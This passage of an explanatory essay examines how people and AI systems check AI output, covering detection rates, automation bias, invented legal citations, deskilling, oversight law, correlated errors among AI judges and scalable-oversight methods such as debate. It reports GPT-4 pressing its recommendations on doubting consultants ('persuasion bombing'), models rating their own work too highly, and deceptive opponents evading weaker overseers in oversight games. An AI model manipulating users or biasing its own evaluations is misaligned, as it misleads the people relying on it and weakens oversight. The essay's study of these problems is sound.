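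An improvement in the AI can cause the same switch. A fast worker with an efficiency of 0.8 but a checking ability of only 0.1 gets 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from unchecked delegation, so the worker does the task by hand and the employer gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation gives the worker 3.8, so the worker switches to it and the employer's value falls to 6.2. The AI would have to succeed about 74% of the time to bring the employer back to 7.2.

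The same upgrade helps the employer when workers had already stopped working by hand. With a worker whose efficiency is 0.5 and who never checks the AI's output, the employer's value rises from 4.9 to 6.2. Before buying a better AI, an employer should therefore consider who will start using it without checking, as well as how much more accurate it is.

Employers could pay workers for checking. If full effort earns a reward of 0.2 and partial effort earns a proportional share, the minimum ability at which checking is worthwhile for a worker falls from 0.18 to 0.14. A worker with an ability of 0.3 catches 31% of errors instead of 23%, and the employer's value, net of the reward, rises from 6.3 to 6.6. But this assumes that the employer can observe real effort. In an office, employers usually observe ticked boxes or minutes with a document open, and workers can produce both without reading anything.

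Penalties for failure work differently. Raising the penalty for a failed task from 6 to 12 makes checking worthwhile for workers with an ability of 0.11 or higher. If the penalty exceeds 17, workers who are too poor at checking to benefit from it go back to doing the task by hand. This is better for the employer than unchecked delegation, but it gives up the AI's help.

### One radiologist

Huang and colleagues use one radiologist's results on 38 chest X-rays to show how to estimate the model's quantities. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions.

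| | Readings that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 44.7% | 172.5 seconds |
| AI alone | 36.8% | Negligible |
| Radiologist with AI | 39.5% | 116.8 seconds |

They infer from these figures that the radiologist spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That is little benefit for the time spent, but the percentages correspond to 14 successes for the AI alone and 15 for the radiologist with AI, so the 9% depends on a single X-ray. It would have been zero if the radiologist with AI had had one fewer success, and about 19% with one more.

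The calculation also assumes that checkers never reject a correct answer (f = 0). The radiologist may have corrected several of the AI's errors but changed some of its correct readings to wrong ones, in which case the true detection rate was higher than 9%. The example shows how an employer could fit the model to its own records. It doesn't test whether workers behave as the model predicts, because Huang and colleagues assume that the radiologist chose the best level of effort and infer from that how much the radiologist valued success.

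### Automation bias

Workers in the model check too little because checking isn't worth it to them, but people also check too little by mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking properly for evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

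A mistaken belief about the AI would have a similar effect in the model. A worker with an ability of 0.3 who thinks the AI succeeds 80% of the time, when it succeeds only 65%, will see no point in checking. The employer's value then falls from 6.3 to 4.9.

Warnings have a mixed record of correcting such beliefs. In an experiment with management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem outside its competence did 23% worse than those without it. Even consultants who had been warned that it could be wrong didn't challenge its output, according to the BCG Henderson Institute. In a Boston University experiment, described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex maths. The students then checked the summaries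 more often, but not the maths.

Making the check easier or more rewarding may help more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation made the answer easier to check, and when they stood to earn more for being right. This supports the model's basic assumption that people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. But mazes are unusually easy to check, and an explanation of a legal argument can be as hard to verify as the argument itself.

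### The burden of checking

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls these demands the "verification burden", a term she links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Part of the burden is mental, because a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking, whereas a writer usually knows when a draft is finished. Checking also takes time, since each error found means a correction and another check. It can be discouraging too, because hours of careful work may find nothing wrong.

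Time spent checking can cancel out the gains from AI without anyone noticing. In a randomised trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them faster. The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so the 19% is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to time the whole job rather than ask people whether AI saved them time. Feigh adds that such studies don't establish that AI slows work down in general.

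Checkers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If checking AI's work is similar, a tenfold drop in the AI's error rate, from 10% to 1%, would reduce the errors that get through only about fivefold. A firm that measured q at the 10% error rate and assumed it hadn't changed would expect 1.6 missed errors per 1,000 results, when the real number would be three.

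### A chatbot that argues back

A checker who suspects an error may ask the AI about it. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, in the working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied what happened when consultants did this. According to MIT Sloan, they logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to choose which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it more intensely instead of reconsidering. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and flooded users with data they hadn't requested. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include those whose conversations the researchers didn't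 analyse.)

A longer defence is not much evidence that an answer is right, because a language model can write one just as easily for a wrong answer. We can't tell from logs like these how many consultants would have reached the right answer if GPT-4 had not argued back, and newer models may behave differently. But a consultant who doubts a profit figure can recalculate it from the spreadsheet, and a lawyer who doubts a cited case can look it up, instead of asking the AI to judge its own work.

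### Invented citations

Lawyers have strong reasons to check citations, and checking is easy, yet invented ones keep reaching the courts. Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

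The worldwide number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, the AI's error rate has fallen, and the number of cases could have dropped without lawyers checking more carefully. The latest figures may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

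The financial penalties are modest. By Vaquill AI's count, 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment among those is $3,000. If a lawyer who files an invented case has a 10% chance of ending up in the database, the expected payment is about $80 (0.1 × 158/587 × $3,000). Embarrassment and the loss of a client probably matter much more to most lawyers, but these also happen only if somebody notices the invented case.

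Training and rules don't solve the problem by themselves. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a November 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery. After learning that quotations in a brief did not exist, a lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm. The cases were real, so only somebody who read them would have found the error. As AI systems invent fewer cases, more of the remaining errors are likely to be false accounts of real ones, which checking that each case exists won't catch.

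Adding readers doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the work. In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case in Charlotin's database, invented cases got past both a prosecutor and a judge, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. Each reader may have assumed someone else had looked the cases up.

### Skill fades without practice

Huang and colleagues model each worker's checking ability as fixed, and in their conference slides they leave learning and skill loss to future work. But people learn to spot errors partly by doing the task themselves, so it would be better to model this ability as growing with practice and declining with disuse.

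In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operators then get little practice, but they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge noted that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators practise least. She also warned that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience.

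Suppose that a worker in the model starts with a checking ability of 1, which falls to 0.3 through lack of practice. The worker then catches 23% of errors instead of 58%, and the share of tasks that succeed falls from 80% to 71%, below the 75% that the worker used to achieve by hand. If ability then drops below 0.18, the worker stops checking and loses even the practice that came from it. The worker's skill at the task itself may fade too, so going back to working by hand might no longer achieve 75%.

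The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

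Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. In the later months, the centres randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without AI, but the comparison between the two periods wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed. The number of examinations also rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, 734 of them with AI, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same centres had achieved without it in the earlier period. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to outweigh the AI's help, or the patients or the working conditions had changed.

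The doctors were also still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and it would be surprising if experts who practised that often lost so much skill within three months. They may instead have come to expect the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them. That would be a problem of effort, and perhaps easier to reverse than lost skill. The study is a good reason to track unaided performance, but weak evidence about how fast skill fades. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas unaided, which is related to catching an AI's mistakes but isn't the same.

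### Improving human checks

A firm can test how well people check by slipping 20 wrong answers into the AI's output and counting how many the checkers reject. It should then remove any they miss so that nobody uses them. If the checkers catch 14, q is about 70%, though with a sample this small it could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so a law firm should plant both invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument, and count them separately.

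Planted errors might also keep checkers alert, because they make errors less rare. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Suppose that an AI is wrong once in 100 results, and that the figures from the visual-search experiment apply. Adding 100 planted errors to 1,000 results raises the share of errors from 1% to about 10%, and checkers then miss 1.6 of the 10 real errors instead of 3. At $5 a check, the 100 extra checks cost $500, or about $360 for each additional real error caught. That is worth paying to catch a serious mistake but not a typo. Checkers who expect more errors may also reject more good results, so the firm should track the false alarm rate too.

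Paying checkers for each error they find gives them a reason to look, and found errors are harder to fake than visible effort. Suppose that an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and that $10 of extra attention per answer would raise q, the share of errors a checker catches, from 40% to 80%. The checker would find one more error in every 50 answers, so a bonus of just over $500 per error would make the extra attention worthwhile. A firm that saves $1,900 with each error caught would gain from paying it. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed $2,500, which is more than the firm saves, so it should accept the lower q. Checkers paid this way also have a reason to report trivial or doubtful errors, so somebody else has to confirm each one before the firm pays.

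Regular unaided work is the obvious way to maintain skill, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. For the law firm, an answer from a lawyer costs $160 and a checked AI answer costs $59 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Having lawyers answer one question in 20 by themselves would add about $5 to the average cost per question. Each percentage point of q is worth about 92 cents, so the practice pays for itself if it keeps q at least five or six points higher than it would otherwise be. If the AI answers the same questions, the firm can also compare the answers to get a fresh estimate of the AI's error rate from lawyers who haven't seen its suggestions.

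Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. If the fall in the Polish study was a loss of skill, doing almost half the work unaided didn't prevent it. A firm that plants errors at regular intervals can at least see whether q is falling, and increase the practice if it is.

### Do oversight rules secure effective checks?

Many laws require a person to oversee AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

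These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

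The requirements address some causes of weak checking, such as a lack of authority or understanding. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure the actual rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the consultants who had been warned about GPT-4 still accepted its errors.

The act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch 58%, slightly less than the 60% one careful person would catch alone.

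Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies can then do harm by making it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm and by shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the person overseeing it. The local counsel in the earlier Delaware case was in much the same position.

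Green's criticism is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be involved. Human checks can work, as in the spinal-fracture study, where clinicians were right in 83% of the cases where they overruled the AI. Green's own proposal allows for this, since a government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

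A welfare office could test how well its caseworkers catch an AI's errors by planting 50 wrong decisions among the AI's recommendations and counting how many the caseworkers reject. If they reject 45, the office has a good case for relying on them. If they reject only 15, about 70% of the AI's errors would reach claimants, and the office should judge the system almost as if nobody were checking it.

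## Using AI to check AI

People are slow and expensive checkers, so an alternative is to have a second AI check the first one's work. In the law firm's example, a lawyer's check cost $30, caught 80% of errors and was worth making only if more than 2.1% of the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose an AI checker costs 50 cents per answer, catches 60% of errors and rejects 2% of good answers. By the break-even rule, its check is worth making whenever the error rate is above 0.2%, even though it misses more errors than the lawyer does. Most of its cost comes from redoing the good answers it rejects, which adds an average of about $2 per answer checked. If it rejected 10% of good answers, the break-even error rate would rise to 0.9%.

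An AI checker doesn't get tired or bored either. People in the visual-search experiment missed more tools when tools were rare, but a model that judges each result in a new session isn't influenced by a run of good results. A reviewer could find the mistake in Epoch's faulty experiment only by looking at the raw output or the settings, and a model can read every line of both.

The main objection is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If one model misreads a precedent as supporting the argument, a second model built in much the same way may misread it too, so its approval is only weak evidence that the first model was right.

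### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the firm rejects any answer that either checker rejects. The formula for the errors that a person and an AI have in common also gives the fraction of errors that both checkers miss.

| Correlation of misses | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
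| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (copies) | 20% | 0% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 80% of errors when tested alone but only 40% of those the first one missed. It may still add as many false alarms as an independent checker would. If each checker rejects 2% of good answers for unrelated reasons, the two together reject about 4%.

A checker can also make the same mistakes as the author of the work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that author tends to make. It cites evidence that stronger models' errors are systematically harder to detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the author's actual errors, because a checker can miss them and still have high overall accuracy.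 For example, if 5% of results are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate but detects none of the errors.

A flawed specification affects the author and every checker. If the firm tells its checkers only to confirm that cases exist and quotations are exact, they would all pass a real but irrelevant case, no matter how many independent checkers it used.

### How similar models' errors are

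*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

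Suppose a model checks an author's answer by solving the question itself and comparing the two answers. If it is also wrong on half of the questions the author gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the author on 60% of those, it will miss 30% of the author's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss 17%.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, but on Helm this added only about two percentage points to their rate of agreement. Raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added over five. As judges, models overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company or family. They underrated more accurate ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. A weak checker therefore raises more false alarms when it checks a stronger model.

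Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, they have half of the possible extra agreement:

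(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities models give each option. By this measure, models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

Some of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and this happens more often with accurate models. Difficult questions could have a similar effect, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 60% against 33%, though they may explain part of the trend with accuracy.

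### Nine judges and about two votes

Many developers try to solve the problem with a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

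effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise this above about 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/φ as k grows.

The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

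Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a test with fixed answers, in which the models picked the better of two chatbot replies, it was equivalent to about 2.0. The judges were models released up to 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for models from late 2026.

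A larger panel of AI judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose that half of an author's answers are right and that each judge accepts 90% of the right ones. A third of the wrong ones are plausible enough to fool any given judge 60% of the time, and the rest never fool any judge. With one judge, 81.8% of the accepted answers are right. With a majority vote among nine, that share falls to 80.3% because the vote accepts more of the plausible wrong answers.

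Adding judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are right whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. In this example, the factor is 1.22 for wrong answers and 1.11 for right ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions, so a user has to test a panel on their own task.

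Repeating the same check has the same weakness. A simulation in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) replaced one check with a majority vote among five. This raised accuracy by 11 points when the errors were independent, by five when all five checks shared a faulty prompt, and lowered it by one when the errors lined up in the worst way. (Accuracy here is the average of the detection rate and the share of good results accepted.)

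Errors can also be correlated when one checker marks several answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker that marked eight answers by a small model to the same maths question. Its errors had a correlation of 0.53, so by Kohli's formula the eight marks carried as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was highest for answers that contained fractions, roots or intervals, and near zero where only the formatting varied.

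### Models that favour their own work

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good work by others. In the Epoch tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it graded output from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference.

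Using another model as the judge removes only part of the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 others to questions with known answers. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked more of a small Qwen model's answers correct (71%) than a larger Llama model's (67%), although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and scores is a correlation, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

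Some self-preference is hard to avoid in a checker. A model that states a false date usually does so because what it has learned makes that date seem the most likely, and it draws on the same knowledge when asked again. Starting a new session, so that the model can't see the conversation in which it wrote the work, doesn't seem to help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a new session raised a combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms from 27.1% to only 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

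### Agreement with experts

Much professional work has no answer key, so researchers compare an AI judge's opinions with those of experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That five-point gap is bigger than it looks, because a grader that picked winners at random would score 50%. If every comparison had a true winner and all errors were independent, these figures would mean that experts pick the true winner about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%.

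Both kinds of agreement were highest on work by weak models, whose faults are easy to see. The grader is therefore least reliable on close comparisons, where users most need help. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading because the grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, and struggled with sounds other than speech.

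Judging research plans seems to be even harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that a Claude model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

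The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, which is only narrowly better than guessing because the margin of error for each model is about ten points. The other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would have been right 77% of the time, by drawing a score for each proposal from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first. Agreement was 83% when the same second researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

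Baig and colleagues found two faults that a user could partly correct. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

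A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. The researchers could also talk to one another. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

AI does much better where experiments can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments, a separate AI coded and ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. Planning experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, and models in *TasteVal* also see a result after each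 choice, so they can discover that their judgment was wrong.

| Choosing the better of two | What settles it | AI judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (Kohli) | Fixed answers | 95.5% | Not measured |
| Professional work (GDPval) | Experts' preferences | 66% | 71% |
| Research proposals (TASTE) | Researchers' preferences | 60% | 77% |

The newest models in the table have the lowest score, so their age can't explain the decline. An AI judge's record on questions with fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will judge a research plan.

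### Helping a weak checker judge a strong author

As AI improves, the system doing a task may know more than any available checker. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. Their methods mostly change what the system has to supply, so that the checker doesn't need to be able to do the task.

#### Smaller steps

The simplest method is to break the work into steps that the checker can judge one at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. For each move, the system made separate calls to the model until one proposal was a set number of votes ahead.

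If the model is right 99% of the time on each move and its errors are independent, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead first is at most 1/(1 + 99³), or about one in 970,000. Over the whole puzzle, that gives a 34% chance of no mistakes. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. But if the model consistently prefers a wrong move at even one step, voting will select that move. Discarding overlong or badly formatted responses, which tended to come from confused reasoning, reduced this risk.

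The puzzle suits this method because people already knew how to divide it into steps, and every step has a definite right answer. A research article has neither advantage, and even if each piece were correct, somebody would still have to check that the whole article is sound.

#### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. If one claims that a 60-page ruling supports the client, the other can point to the paragraph that says otherwise, and the judge has to read only that paragraph. The method works if refuting a lie is easier than defending one and the judge can settle the last point in dispute.

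In an experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Quotations from the story made many claims easy to check, so judging would be harder if the debaters' advantage were much greater expertise rather than access to the text.

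An honest debater may also know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, offers a theoretical solution. One AI divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The honest side can then win without doing much more computing than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. That condition may fail for a long proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole proof.

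*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) used Elo ratings to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows, in four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. At a gap of 400 points, which would normally give the stronger side odds of ten to one, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The paper also modelled chains in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

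Debate did much better than the other games, but still succeeded only about half the time. The opponents in these games were trying to deceive the overseer, while most errors in legal research or accounting are honest mistakes, so the percentages are not detection rates for ordinary work. The gap between an author and its checker can also be much smaller than 400 points.

#### Authors trained to be checkable

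Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In a *prover-verifier game*, they train a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model to write both right solutions that the small one accepts and wrong solutions that fool it. The small model then trains on the wrong solutions, and the process repeats.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used this method on school maths problems. The small model became harder to fool, and people with limited time also became better at judging the large model's solutions. When the researchers trained only for right answers, the large model's solutions became harder for people to check. Training it to write solutions that were easy to follow improved its accuracy less.

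Training against a fixed test leaves only the errors that the test misses. Improving the checker during training partly solves this problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) applied a related idea to written proofs. One model graded proofs and listed their faults, a further check confirmed that the faults were real, and the model writing the proofs learned to find and fix faults before submitting them. With many attempts and checks per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates.

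Both projects could compare the checker's verdicts with known answers or expert grades. Without either, developers can't tell whether a clear solution is also correct, and the AI writing the solutions may learn to be persuasive instead.

#### Interactive proofs

The strongest guarantee comes from computer science. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how a weak computer can check a long calculation by a powerful one that it doesn't trust. The calculation has to consist of layers, each computed from the one below. The checker asks the powerful computer questions that reduce the claimed result to a claim about the next layer down. It repeats this until the remaining claim is only about the original input, and it can check that claim itself.

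The questions work because a false claim is unlikely to pass random tests. At each stage, the prover must send a short polynomial formula, which the checker evaluates at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. If the checker chooses from a billion points, a false polynomial has at most three chances in a billion of passing that test. Greater intelligence doesn't improve the prover's odds, so the checker can be weaker than the prover.

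The method requires somebody to write the task as an exact calculation, and it saves the most work when that calculation has few layers. Systems based on related ideas are now practical for some uses. In 2025 the company Succinct reported proving more than 93% of a sample of blocks of Ethereum transactions in under 12 seconds each, using a cluster of graphics processors. The method can't check a legal memo, because deciding whether a memo is right isn't an exact calculation. Lean already gives a comparable guarantee for mathematical proofs.

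### Getting more from an AI check

A checker from a different model family is a reasonable start, but it may not add much. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, when the other model was GPT-5.4, the strongest available, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A small, cheap model from another developer was no better than Claude. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

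The experiment has other limits. It has a single author, who couldn't verify some of the records for the Claude reviews. It also used planted errors, so it can't show how well another model catches Claude's own mistakes, where a different model should help most.

Giving the checker different evidence can help more than using a different model. A checker that reads only the author's summary can't detect what the summary leaves out, so the law firm should give it the full text of each case. Evidence also matters when several checkers vote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of AI agents approving payments in which one rule counted independent sources of evidence instead of votes. That rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule that was equally safe.

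A checker with tools can run a program, open a web page or recalculate a spreadsheet, and so find out things that no model could tell from reading alone. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished files into images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 was checking its own work, but the images gave it information it didn't have when it wrote the files.

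Even when two AIs agree, the detection rate still needs to be measured. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second developer's model to audit their review, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Planting errors gives a better estimate of the detection rate than agreement does, as it does with human checkers, but the planted errors should include mistakes the author has really made. A checker might catch 90% of the errors someone creates by changing a date or a name, but far fewer of the author's own.

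Suppose the law firm has kept 40 wrong answers that its lawyers caught in the AI's work. It mixes them with good answers and gives them all to two AI checkers. Each checker catches 28 of the 40, or 70%. If their misses were independent, the two together should catch about 36. Instead, the second catches only four of the 12 that the first missed, so the pair catches 32. The second checker's detection rate on errors that the first misses is therefore 33%, although with only 12 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The collection also contains no errors that the lawyers overlooked, so the firm should add any that come to light later, such as those pointed out by an opposing lawyer.

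## Relying on results that no person has checked

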